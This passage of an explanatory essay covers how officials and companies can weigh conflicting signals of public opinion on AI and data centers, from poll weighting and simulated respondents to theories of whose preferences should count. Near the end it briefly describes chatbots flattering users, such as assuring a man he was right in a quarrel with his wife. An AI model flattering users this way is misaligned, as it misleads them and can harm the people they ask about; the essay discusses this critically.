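By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law regulating AI, but it had acted on some narrower harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

Low salience is one reason that popular regulation did not become law. Suppose a legislator's supporters have the same views as respondents in the Navigator poll, in which 66% wanted more regulation of AI. The poll result would be the same whether one in 40 or one in ten of that 66% would abandon the legislator over the issue. If one in 40 would, voting against regulation would lose the legislator 1.65% of supporters, and a well-funded opponent could easily do more damage. If one in ten would, the loss would be 6.6%, and the legislator would have to take the issue much more seriously.

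Companies, by contrast, care about individual clauses in a bill and can pay people to track them. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favored strict AI rules. Its backers included Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Supporters of regulation later organized too, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one of their groups in February 2026. Money doesn't guarantee victory for either side, but it can make an issue politically risky for a legislator even when few voters are thinking about it.

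Authority is also divided, because a federal law normally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a minority can block it. Opponents of regulation have faced the same obstacle. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress had not set national rules or stopped states from making their own, and the president turned to an executive order.

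Finally, "more regulation" can mean many different laws. People who want it may be thinking about children's chatbots, job losses or human extinction. A bill on one of these can disappoint most of the people who told pollsters they wanted regulation. Opponents of a particular data center have a simpler demand, which a county board can often grant with one vote.

### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

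In one poll, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because an issue can matter to many voters without changing who they vote for.

If 55% of voters called AI a major factor, but 95% of that group would have picked the same candidate anyway, AI would have changed the choices of less than 3% of voters. Some of those changes would have canceled out. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so fewer races were close enough for such a small shift to decide.

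The poll question probably also overstates how much AI mattered, because a voter can easily call AI a major factor and say the same about prices, health care and immigration. The answers are harder to interpret because the question combines AI with data centers, so someone worried about an electricity bill would count along with someone worried about losing control of AI.

The side favoring restrictions won in both Trump and Harris towns, which shows how people can vote on data centers without changing parties. A Republican who opposes the local data center can vote against it and for a Republican member of Congress on the same ballot.

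Researchers could measure the effect on candidates more directly by interviewing the same voters before and after a data center proposal becomes public, and comparing them with voters in similar places without one. If support for a candidate who favored the project fell only where it was proposed, that would be good evidence that the issue had changed votes. To separate the effect of AI from that of data centers, they would also need races in which the candidates disagreed about regulating AI but agreed about construction.

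## How can conflicting signals be combined into one estimate?

In 2026, 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool and 57% called AI bad for society. The average of these figures, 64.5%, is meaningless because one measures use and the other measures opinion. Before combining signals, an official should check that they measure the same thing.

One test is whether the two signals could differ even if neither contained any error. If they could, the official should report them side by side. Someone can use AI and think it is bad for society, so the figures for use and opinion could both be exactly right. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in seven countries preferred regulation that puts safety first, but averaging that result with chatbot subscriptions wouldn't be useful, because subscribers don't choose between regulations.

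A survey and a deliberative poll could differ without either being wrong, because only the deliberators have studied the issue. To combine them, an official first has to choose a quantity to estimate that both measure imperfectly, such as the share of residents who would vote for a policy after an ordinary campaign. Those voters would know more than most survey respondents but less than people who had spent a weekend studying the subject.

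### Noise and bias

Suppose a large county wants to know what share of residents would vote to have an AI system answer its phone line, with staff available on request. It has a survey, a deliberative poll and records from a trial in which callers could stay with the AI or wait for a person. A simple model describes each of them:

signal = true value + bias + noise

Noise is chance error, which shrinks as more people take part. Bias, such as the effect of wording or self-selection, remains however large the sample is. The county doesn't know the size of each bias, or it would subtract it. But it can estimate how large the bias is likely to be from how far similar signals have missed in the past. It then weights each signal as follows:

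weight = 1 ÷ (noise² + bias uncertainty²)

The table gives noise and bias uncertainty as standard deviations, or typical errors, in percentage points. The 95% margins pollsters usually publish are about twice the noise figures.

| Signal | Support | Noise | Bias uncertainty | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 46% | 2 | 6 | 1/40 | 44% |
| Phone records | 70% | 0.1 | 20 | 1/400 | 4% |
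| Deliberative poll | 54% | 3 | 5 | 1/34 | 52% |

The estimate is the weighted average:

(46/40 + 70/400 + 54/34) ÷ (1/40 + 1/400 + 1/34) ≈ 51

The combined estimate's typical error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or about 4 percentage points. The 95% range is therefore roughly 43% to 59%, so the county can't tell whether a majority would vote for the AI phone line.

Reducing the noise in the phone records to 0.1 points takes about 210,000 independent calls, yet dropping them all would only change the estimate from 51% to 50%. Millions more calls wouldn't help, because almost all the uncertainty in these records comes from bias. If the county weighted the signals by noise alone, it would get 69.9%, give or take 0.1, which is probably far too high.

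Large datasets can also contain fewer people than they seem to. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson, 2026) used more than 80,000 trip records from only 100 people. If the same few residents made most of the county's calls, the noise would be well above 0.1.

The method's weak point is the bias uncertainty column, which rests on judgment. If the company selling the phone system persuaded the county that such records are typically off by only 5 points, the estimate would rise to 59%. The county should therefore set the bias uncertainties before it sees the results.

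The age of a signal also matters, more for some questions than for others. Opposition to local data centers rose so fast in 2026 that anyone using a spring survey in summer would have had to allow for a large bias. But over the same months, the share of people saying the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68% in Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys.

### Ten polls with the same slant

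The calculation assumes that the three biases are unrelated. But if the county recruited the survey respondents and the deliberators from the same online panel, both groups may be unusually keen on technology. If those two biases had a correlation of 0.8, the estimate would barely change, but its typical error would rise from 4.2 to 5.3 points.

Shared bias matters more when there are many similar signals. Suppose ten polls each have noise of 2 points and bias uncertainty of 6. Their average has a typical error of 2 points if their biases are unrelated, but 6 points if they all share one bias, which is hardly better than the 6.3 of a single poll. National polls on AI could be close to the shared-bias case if they used similar questions and panels, and agreement among ten of them would then be weaker evidence than it looks.

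### Which signal is wrong?

The county's three signals range from 46% to 70%, far more than noise can explain, so at least one must be biased. The disagreement doesn't show which, because the signals fit true support of 46% and 70% equally well. If true support is 46%, the survey is right, the deliberative poll is 8 points too high and the phone records are 24 points too high. If it is 70%, the phone records are right and the other two are too low.

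To choose between them, the county needs an anchor, a case where it knows the true value. A binding vote is a good one. Suppose a neighboring county held a referendum on the same policy and 49% voted for it. Before the vote, the same three kinds of signal had put support there at 45%, 71% and 56%.

| Signal | Error in the neighboring county | This county's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
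| Survey | −4 | 46% | 50% |
| Phone records | +22 | 70% | 48% |
| Deliberative poll | +7 | 54% | 47% |

The corrected signals nearly agree. If biases typically differ by about 3 points between the two counties, the combined estimate is 48%, give or take 2 points. The phone records now get more than half the weight, because bias was their only flaw. A company with huge amounts of usage data would therefore gain more from a few good anchors than from more data.

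A vote measures only the opinions of people who turned out, and the places that hold votes may be unusual. The ballot measures of November 2026 could still serve as a benchmark for polls about data centers, but there is no such vote for most questions about AI itself.

A sample that overstates opposition to data centers may also overstate support for AI regulation, so an official could try using the correction for one question to adjust the other. The size of the adjustment depends on how strongly the two errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3 and the errors are similar in size, a 5-point error on data centers would suggest an error of only 1.5 points on regulation. The correlation may well be weak, because heavy AI users in the Annenberg survey opposed data centers almost as often as non-users but were much less worried about AI.

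### Combining survey choices with real ones

Companies and governments often want to predict demand for something that doesn't exist yet. Real choices contain no information about the new feature, and survey choices may not match what people would do. The transport researchers Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed estimating both together in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). The method works like this:

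1. Researchers collect real choices, along with survey choices between options that include the new feature.
2. They assume that each person gives every option a score by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. People usually pick the option with the highest score, but random influences sometimes lead them to pick another.
3. Features that appear in both sources get the same weights, on the assumption that people make the same trade-offs in a survey as in real life.
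4. Each source also gets its own constants, which absorb biases such as a general enthusiasm for trains among survey respondents.
5. A scale factor multiplies the survey scores. It is below 1 if survey answers are more random than real choices.
6. A computer finds the weights, constants and scale factor that make all the observed choices most likely.
7. Researchers forecast with the constants from real choices, adding the survey's weight for the new feature.

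Suppose a company is considering a chatbot that independent auditors have checked. In real purchases, each extra $10 a month lowers a chatbot's score by 0.4. In the survey, the same increase lowers the score by only 0.2, and an audit raises it by 0.3. The scale factor is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, so the audit's weight in real purchases should be 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Between two otherwise identical chatbots, 57% of survey respondents would choose the audited one, compared with a predicted 65% of buyers. The audit is worth $15 a month in both cases.

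The scale factor corrects for careless answers but not for exaggeration. If respondents overstated how much they care about audits, purchase data couldn't reveal it, because no chatbot on the market has that feature. And if price is the only feature the survey and purchase data share, researchers can't tell whether respondents were careless or just more willing to spend hypothetical money. They need several shared features to separate these explanations.

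Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada used the method in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* for a Japanese rail operator that planned to run more trains with high-grade cars. Real choices implied that business travelers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour, survey choices implied 400 yen, and the joint model estimated 560. The scale factor was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so survey answers were about as consistent as real choices. The model predicted that increasing these trains from 4 to 13 a day would add about 290,000 rail trips a year, or 5%. It reproduced current passenger numbers almost exactly because the researchers had chosen its constants to match actual shares of travel, so that match does not test the forecast.

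In a stricter test, *Reality Check* (Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg, 2008) combined a General Motors survey experiment on minivans with purchases by other people, then checked the model on 4,514 purchases that had been set aside. The combined model gave the minivan a person bought a typical probability of 11.7%. A model based on the survey alone gave it 7.0%, which was worse than the 8.4% from simply using each minivan's market share.

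Adding real purchases changed the estimated appeal of many brands but hardly changed the weights on price and styling. A survey about chatbots might likewise be informative about how users trade price against privacy but wrong about how attached they are to ChatGPT.

In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) do not assume that people make the same trade-offs in surveys as in life. They use survey answers to learn what kind of person is answering, even if that person exaggerates. They applied this method to older Americans who had estimated how likely they were to be working in two years under different states of health. The answers implied that poor health would make people about 24 percentage points more likely to be out of work. When the researchers instead compared what people with similar answers later did in good and poor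 health, the effect was smaller and close to the estimate from actual choices alone. Most of the gap between the estimates from survey answers and from actual choices therefore seems to have come from hypothetical bias.

This approach could help researchers interpret the views of people whose jobs require AI. If these people like AI more than other workers do, the requirement may have made them like it more, or people who already liked AI may have taken those jobs. Researchers could ask workers before they take a job how they would feel about AI if the job required it and if it didn't. They could then compare workers who gave the same pair of answers but took jobs that differed in whether they required AI.

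### Opinion in places with few respondents

County boards decide whether to allow data centers, but a national survey of 1,500 Americans includes nobody from most counties. Multilevel regression with poststratification estimates local opinion from such a survey. It predicts people's answers from where they live and traits like age and education, then averages the predictions for each county, weighting them by census counts of residents with each combination of traits.

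Suppose 70% of Americans over 50 and 50% of younger adults oppose a local data center. In a county where 60% of adults are over 50, these rates would give an estimate of 62% opposition. If the survey included five residents of that county and all five were opposed, a model that combines their answers with the national pattern would raise the estimate to only about 64%, assuming counties typically differ by about 5 points after accounting for age. If the survey included 500 residents, their answers would count for more than the national pattern.

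The method works well for some questions. Phillips and Lax, in *How do we estimate public opinion in the states*, compared it with splitting national polls by state, using more than 100 surveys on same-sex marriage. Both approaches worked well with plenty of data, but the method did better with small samples and could produce accurate estimates from a single large national survey. However, Gelman (2013), in *Mister P*, reported that researchers who checked the method on a wider set of questions found that it worked much better for some than for others.

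In *Accurate Local-Level Estimation of U.S. Public Opinion* (Morris, 2026), the pollster G. Elliott Morris tested a commercial version on past elections. The model's typical error for 2024 was 1.6 points for the presidential vote by state and 3.4 points for House districts, and it correctly predicted the winner in 386 of 393 contested districts. Morris developed the product and chose some of its features by comparing their results on this same test, so it may do worse on new elections. Its typical error for the 2022 House elections was 3.9 points.

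Election results are also easier to estimate than opinions on AI, because past votes predict future ones well. Even so, in a large academic survey that Morris used, respondents were still 2.4 points too Democratic after being matched on demographics and location, so the model also needed data on party membership.

Opinion on data centers is harder to estimate because party predicts it much less well. The most important local factor may be whether a company has proposed a data center nearby, which the census doesn't record. A model that leaves this out would give similar estimates for two similar counties even if residents of one had spent six months fighting a project. Researchers could add records of proposed projects to the model and check its estimates against the results in counties that have voted.

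### Measuring intensity with a budget

None of these estimates takes account of how strongly people feel. Researchers can ask people to name a price, as the National Security Institute did for data centers, but then wealthy people tend to ask for more. In a quadratic voting survey, everyone gets the same budget of credits to spend on several issues. One vote on an issue costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and so on:

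cost in credits = (number of votes)²

Suppose the claims clerk has 100 credits and four proposals. She casts eight votes against the data center behind her street (64 credits), five for strict AI regulation (25), three for chatbots that cite their sources (9) and one for longer library hours (1). A ninth vote against the data center would take 17 more credits, nearly twice what she spent on the proposal about sources. Because each additional vote on a proposal takes more credits than the last, she is discouraged from spending all her credits on her main concern. If every vote took one credit, she might as well cast all 100 against the data center.

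When people can cast several votes on one issue, a minority with strong feelings can outweigh a majority with weak ones. If one resident casts eight votes against a data center and three neighbors each cast two votes for it, the total is eight against and six in favor, even though three of the four people support it.

Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared quadratic surveys with ordinary graded scales in two randomized experiments with online workers, reported in *"I Can Show What I Really Like"*. When people had enough credits, their quadratic answers matched their behavior in choices with real consequences more closely than their graded answers did. This is promising, but short experiments with online workers are a limited test of how residents would use credits in a dispute in their own town.

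The method can show that the clerk cares more about the data center than about the library, but not that she cares more about the data center than her neighbor does. Everyone gets the same 100 credits, even someone indifferent to all four proposals. The results also depend on which issues are listed. If researchers added rent and health care, many people would move credits away from AI, which would make the survey a worse guide to views on AI policy but a better guide to salience.

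### Polls of simulated people

Simulating survey respondents with AI models is much cheaper than interviewing people. Wu, Han and Ren (2025) did this in *What AI Speaks for Your Community* to estimate local opinion on data centers. They created 1,000 simulated residents each for Taylor County, Texas, and Loudoun County, Virginia, matching their ages, incomes and other traits to census data. The models read a description of the county and a hypothetical data center, then answered 13 questions as each resident. The simulations, including repeats with other models, cost $36.20.

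In Taylor County, 44% of residents simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5 supported the data center and 2% opposed it. In Loudoun County, 10% supported it and 15% opposed it. Most of the others were neutral.

These figures are hard to reconcile with surveys of real people. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 national Heatmap News poll in which 44% would support a local data center and 42% would oppose it. That poll had no neutral option, which explains some of the gap. But the Annenberg survey in early 2026 did have one, and 49% were opposed. In August 2026, the Texas Politics Project (2026) found that 57% of Texas voters opposed a data center in their community. Opposition had grown by then and a county can differ from its state, but neither is likely to explain a figure as low as 2%. A VCU Wilder School poll found that most people in northern Virginia, which includes Loudoun County, opposed additional data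 centers.

The choice of AI model also strongly affected the results. When Alibaba's Qwen-Max simulated the residents of Taylor County, 91% saw the economic effects as positive, compared with 20% when GPT-5 simulated them. About 40% of GPT-5's residents did not trust the government to regulate the project, compared with almost none of Qwen-Max's. The simulated residents were suspiciously alike, with 97% of GPT-5's worried about the environment.

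The simulation did better at identifying what people worry about. Water use and utility bills were the top concerns, as they often are in real polls. A council could reasonably use simulated residents to draft a questionnaire and look for issues it had missed.

Tests on other subjects have had mixed results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) also gave models detailed data on real individuals, but across 19 new studies, the models' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the people's answers, and varied less. Both tests used older models,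 and current ones might do better. But a simulation based on interviews still requires interviewing people, and one based on census data alone uses much less information about each person.

In the county's bias and noise model, simulated respondents are a signal with very little noise and a large, unknown bias. A thousand residents simulated by one AI model share that model's bias, so adding another thousand does little to improve the estimate, as was the case with adding more phone records.

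Anchoring such simulations to real polls could make them more useful. Wu and colleagues describe a method for this, conformal prediction, but did not carry it out. Suppose researchers had real polls from 19 counties and compared each with its simulation. They would rank the 19 gaps by size and take the 18th smallest, say 22 points. If a new county resembles the others, the true figure there should be within 22 points of its simulation at least 90% of the time. A simulated 44% would then mean anything from 22% to 66%. That range is too wide to tell a council much about public opinion, but it would show the council how uncertain the simulation is.

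### What to publish with the number

A county or company that bases a decision on a combined estimate should publish the signals behind it, so that others can check whether they belong together. For the AI phone line, the county could publish a table like this one:

| Signal | Question | Population and method | Likely direction of bias | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Would you vote for this? | 625 adults, chosen at random from addresses | Too low, because few respondents have tried it | 46% |
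| Phone records | Will you stay with the AI or wait for a person? | People who called during the trial | Too high, because waiting took longer | 70% |
| Deliberative poll | Would you vote for this, now that you have studied it? | 278 volunteers, weighted to match the census | Too high, because volunteers use AI more | 54% |

The earlier calculation treated errors in either direction as equally likely. If the county can estimate what share of callers stayed with the AI only to avoid waiting, it should subtract that share from the 70% before combining the signals. It should also publish the weights, so that residents who trust the phone records more or less than the county does can redo the calculation.

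Good pollsters already publish part of the uncertainty in their estimates. The Texas Politics Project reports that YouGov interviewed 1,200 registered voters online between August 5 and 13, with a margin of error of 2.83 percentage points, or 3.58 after weighting. The larger margin means the weighted sample is about as informative as a simple random sample of 750 people. But both margins cover only random sampling error, so readers still have to guess how much online volunteers might differ from other Texans.

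An average can also hide disagreement among the public. In the Texas result, 57% were opposed and 30% in favor overall, but Republicans were almost evenly split, with 45% in favor and 43% opposed. In the seven-country study of AI regulation, managers and professionals with high incomes and degrees put less weight on safety than other people. Officials often belong to that group, so they may be surprised by how much the rest of the public cares about safety.

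The county should also publish the range with the estimate. A headline of "51% support" would suggest a majority, but the evidence is consistent with anything from a clear defeat to a comfortable win.

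## Which signal should decide which question?

Suppose the county with the AI phone line could measure opinion perfectly and learned that 51% of residents would vote for the line. The county would still have to decide whether a bare majority is enough, whether people who call every week should count for more than people who never call, and whether everyone has a right to reach a human. It could poll residents on these questions too, but then it would have to decide whose answers to follow. At some point it has to judge who should have the authority to decide, and it can't learn that from any measurement.

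Philosophers and economists have defended several such views. They give authority to different signals, and each view suits some decisions much better than others.

### Letting people choose for themselves

Welfare economists usually give the most authority to behavior. The claims clerk from earlier sections knows better than any official whether a blunt chatbot suits her. If she picks badly, she bears most of the consequences and can switch. Following her choices also treats her as an adult, which matters even if an expert would have chosen better.

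People's choices can conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a way to respect those choices anyway, by counting option A as better for someone than option B if she never picks B when A is available. Suppose a user always picks a warm or a plain tone over a curt one, but takes whichever comes first in the menu when choosing between warm and plain. Her choices give the company good reason not to use the curt tone. They don't show which of the other two is better for her, and Bernheim and Rangel would leave those two unranked rather than guess what she truly prefers.

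Bernheim and Rangel would also leave out choices that people make without understanding their options. American visitors to Britain get hurt because they often look only left before stepping into the road, while the traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they wanted to take the risk. Similarly, if the clerk prefers an answer because she believes the regulation it cites exists, her choice doesn't show that she wants invented regulations. But an official can't discard a choice just because it looks foolish. Bernheim and Rangel look for evidence that the person misunderstood, such as the result of a simple test of what she knew. For young children and people with dementia, whose choices may nearly all be suspect, they suggest relying on the choices of similar people who do understand the options.

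Their approach helps less when someone fully understands her options and still changes her mind. On Sunday, a user sets her chatbot to criticize her writing candidly. On Monday, with a draft in front of her, she prefers a flattering answer. Kleinberg and colleagues, who model people as having an impulsive and a reflective side, would follow Sunday's choice. But someone could object that she knew how the criticism felt only on Monday. Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking her which choice should count doesn't help, because she would again be answering at a distance from the experience. A company that enforces the Sunday setting may be right, but it is making an ethical judgment that her choices don't settle.

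Choices should count for much less when other people bear the consequences. An employer who buys hiring software chooses for the applicants too. Economists' standard reply is to make the buyer pay for the harm, much as Oregon tries to make data centers pay for their share of the grid. That works well for electricity, which has a price, but it is much harder to put a price on being wrongly rejected for a job.

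A further objection is that the available options can shape what people want. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016; first published in 1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A policymaker who cares only about satisfying preferences would conclude that the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But the fox dislikes them only because it can't have them, so its dislike can't justify keeping them from it. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. A job applicant who has heard only from machines for years may tell a pollster that she doesn't need a human to read her application, but an employer shouldn't treat her answer as consent.

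Sellers can also shape preferences. As described earlier, confiding in an AI can make people more likely to choose one again. When a company cites those later choices as proof of demand, its own product has partly created that demand.

This objection can go too far, since experience shapes every preference, even a taste for olives. Some applicants may have good reasons to prefer a machine, and officials who dismiss any preference they dislike as adaptive would be treating adults like children. It is safer to add the missing option and see whether people still hold the preference. If applicants can easily ask for a human reader and still don't, their indifference deserves much more weight.

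### Counting everyone once

Buyers with more money have more influence on what companies make. Nobody expects a market to be equal, as Verba observed, but democracy is supposed to give equal consideration to everyone's needs. This is the best argument for giving surveys authority, because a good survey seeks out people who would never write to a legislator and counts them the same as those who do.

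The main objection to surveys is that they count people who barely care as much as people whose lives will change. Verba largely accepted this. In his research with colleagues, Americans with strong views against abortion focused 58% of their political activity on that issue, compared with 11% for those with strong views in favor of abortion rights. He thought officials were right to pay such an intense minority more attention than its numbers warranted.

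But Verba thought differently about people who stay silent because they lack money or skills. Americans on the main welfare program for poor families were more than twice as likely as Social Security recipients to report serious trouble paying for basic needs. Yet Social Security recipients were three times as likely to have taken political action about their program. Verba thought one of the most valuable uses of surveys was to find people whose silence doesn't mean indifference.

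Intensity also raises the question of what officials should count equally. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, discusses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that each person's preferences follow the standard axioms of rational choice, that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the decision-maker follows the axioms too and prefers whatever everyone prefers. The decision-maker's score for an outcome must then be a weighted sum of everyone's scores:

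*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Counting everyone's welfare equally can give the opposite answer to counting their votes equally. Suppose a data center would be worth 1 point to each of four residents and −8 to a fifth. The total is −4, so a decision-maker who adds up welfare would refuse the project, although the residents would vote for it by four to one. But nobody knows how to show that one person's 8 is on the same scale as another's 1. This is one reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an AI system should aim to maximize such a sum. Voting avoids the problem because it doesn't count how much each person gains or loses.

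Another objection to equal voice is that people answer questions they know little about. Verba replied that they know their own lives and needs better than anyone. On this view, a legislator should give a lot of weight to people's answers about whether software has ever rejected them without explanation, and much less to their answers about which company should be liable for a faulty hiring test.

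### Giving more say to those with more at stake

If a data center will hum outside someone's bedroom for thirty years, it seems unfair to give her view the same weight as that of someone two hundred miles away. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey (2010) argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. This is the best argument for giving local protest authority as well as treating it as evidence. People who bear a harm also tend to know more about it, which is one reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing the people most directly affected to judge whether an AI system's answers are harmful.

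But giving the most affected people a veto can cost everyone else a lot. Suppose a data center would cost 200 neighboring households $5,000 each and benefit 100,000 households elsewhere by $20 each. A neighborhood veto would stop the project even though a regional vote would easily approve it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle doesn't automatically lead to either result. It would give each neighboring household 250 times the say of a household elsewhere. The neighbors would have a third of the total influence, because they could lose $1 million while others could gain $2 million. If everyone voted for their own financial interest, the project would go ahead. The gains would be large enough to pay the neighbors $1 million and leave $1 million over, so approving the project without paying them would be hard to defend.

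The principle is hard to apply because someone has to estimate people's stakes, and people have an incentive to exaggerate their own. It is also unclear who counts as affected. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that if the principle covers everyone a decision might affect, nearly everyone should have a say in nearly everything. For example, a data center in Ohio may serve a student in Kenya. Weighting people by their stakes reduces this problem, since the student's stake in any one data center is tiny, but millions of tiny stakes can add up to more than the neighbors'.

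### Following people who have studied the question

James Fishkin defends deliberation by asking why a government, which has to decide something, should follow a majority that hasn't thought about the issue when it could follow one that has (*Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, 2020). In a 2011 deliberative poll on whether Japan should privatize its pension system, support for privatization fell from 69% to 29% once participants had considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. According to Fishkin, the government eventually followed the logic of the post-deliberation result.

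In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) objects that people who didn't take part in a panel have no good reason to accept what it decides. She considers two possible reasons and rejects both. If the panel deserves to decide because it makes better judgments, then experts might deserve it even more, and it becomes hard to explain why ordinary people should vote at all. If it deserves to decide because its members are like everyone else, deliberation weakens that claim by changing them, so they may no longer represent the public by the end.

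In the Japanese panel, at least 40 of every 69 participants who initially supported privatization must have stopped supporting it. A supporter outside the panel can guess that she would probably have changed her mind too, but she can't know. Lafont thinks that asking her to accept the panel's conclusion anyway is asking for blind deference.

Fishkin replies that her deference needn't be blind, because a good deliberative poll shows why people changed their minds, and she can judge those reasons for herself. He compares choosing between the two majorities to choosing between a jury's votes before and after a trial, where nobody would convict on the first vote. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a jury applies a law that already has public authority. Lafont also notes that courts exclude jurors who are likely to be biased, so they don't try to mirror the public.

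In a later reply to critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. The distinction helps show that Fishkin's reply leaves out the question of control. When a panel publishes its reasons, outsiders gain information but no control over the decision.

Fishkin accepts that panels are second best to Deliberation Day, a proposed national holiday on which the government would pay every voter to discuss the issues in small groups. If nearly everyone took part, hardly anyone would have to defer to others' judgment. But no country has tried this, so it doesn't give today's panels any more authority.

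The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Open Democracy* (2020) and would let randomly chosen assemblies make laws. She argues that citizens already live under laws made by legislators who are much less like them than such an assembly would be, and that her system would give everyone an equal chance to serve. The public could also propose topics and force a referendum. The power to force a referendum is crucial because voters can't remove assembly members at the next election, as they can legislators.

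A company that convenes a panel has a weaker claim than any of these, because it chooses the questions and users can't force a referendum on the answers. The panel's advice may still be good, but it doesn't give the company the right to tell users that they have consented.

### Wishes that shouldn't count, and people who can't express any

All these views would let some majority do terrible things if its desire to do them were strong enough. The usual safeguard is a right, such as the right not to face discrimination, which rules out certain outcomes whatever people want. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Goodin proposed the stricter safeguard of removing some preferences before anyone counts them.

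Suppose many of a shop's customers would rather not deal with staff who stutter. A right would stop the owner from using AI to screen out such applicants, but the customers' unmet wish could still count as a loss. Under Goodin's filter, it wouldn't count at all. He argues that ignoring such preferences can respect people rather than insult them, because people often don't want the preferences they have, and leave them out when they argue in public. Public discussion therefore filters out some of these preferences.

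Whoever runs the filters may remove views just because they are inconvenient. An AI company could label complaints about its products as ignorance, and a government could call opposition to a data center selfish. Legislators can limit this risk by writing the filters into law before a dispute starts, as they have done with discrimination law, and counting every other preference.

Some people have no chance to express a preference. American voters and companies make decisions about chatbots that people use in most of the world. People born in 2060 will live with the results of today's choices but can't answer a survey, cancel a subscription or attend a hearing. Better sampling can't fix this, so someone has to speak for them. Wales, for example, has a commissioner for future generations who advises public bodies. A commissioner can only guess what future people will want, but can safely assume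 they will need a livable climate and a government they can still change.

### Norms for the job an AI does

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, as a good doctor or referee does, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. The raters who train chatbots already work somewhat like this. When a company asks them whether an answer is harmless, they judge it against a standard rather than report what they would enjoy.

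They suggest several norms for a general assistant. It should recognize that it may not know what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it should help the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It should put the user's deeper values ahead of a passing request, and it shouldn't harm others on the user's behalf.

Who writes the norms then matters a great deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its norms. Gabriel took a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, arguing that people who disagree about morality should look for fair principles they could all endorse, instead of trying to prove whose morality is true. He considered three ways to find such principles. People could look for values that different moral traditions share, such as human rights. They could ask which rules they would pick if they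 didn't know their own place in society. Or they could combine their views through voting or a similar procedure.

People may not agree on what they want from AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this often doesn't matter, because each group can have its own system when that system barely affects outsiders. Where people need a shared rule, they suggest that developers could follow norms the parties would agree to if they negotiated. This suggestion is much less convincing, since a developer can easily claim that everyone would have accepted the rule it already wanted. Actual negotiation with people who can refuse is slower, but a far better check on the developer.

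Norms also change after a company trains its model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the usual training methods fix the standard when raters give their judgments and don't automatically update it once people are using the model. An agreed norm therefore needs a review date.

### The views applied to three decisions

The table shows whom each view would put in charge of three decisions, or what it would require.

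| View | Chatbot's default tone | Rule on AI in hiring | Data center permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | Each user | Little guidance, since applicants don't choose the software | Landowners, and neighbors who accept payment |
| Equal voice | The majority of users | Voters, through their legislature | Voters across the region |
| Affected interests | Users, and people they ask about | Mainly applicants | Mainly neighbors |
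| Considered opinion | A panel on limits to flattery | A panel on testing and liability | A panel on local costs and regional benefits |
| Rights and agreed norms | Honesty in every tone | Job-related criteria, reasons and an appeal | Basic limits on noise and water use |

### A chatbot's default tone

The views come closest to agreement on tone, because it mostly affects the user. The clerk can have a warm chatbot and her colleague a blunt one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that participants often allowed for this kind of choice by separating what AI should do by default from what it should do on request. One wanted it never to sound human unless the user asked.

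Individual choice and the norms for a good assistant conflict over flattery. If a user keeps choosing it, individual choice favors giving it to her, at least when she knows what she is getting, but the norms forbid it when it misleads her. The people she asks about also have an interest in the answer. When a man describes a quarrel with his wife and the chatbot assures him that he was right, his wife may be harmed.

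A sensible mixed rule would let users control the chatbot's warmth, humor and length, but not whether it tells the truth. In the same study, 18% of participants objected to AI pushing a position or showing bias, so a user's choice of tone shouldn't change the substance of its answers about politics either.

The company still needs a default tone for people who never open the settings. Giving everyone an equal voice would mean choosing the most popular tone, but it may be popular only because people are used to it. The company could instead assign each new user one of several tones at random, show every new user how to switch a week later, and adopt the tone that the fewest abandon. It should also ask users after a few days whether the advice turned out well, in case they keep the tone that flatters them most.

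### A rule on AI in hiring

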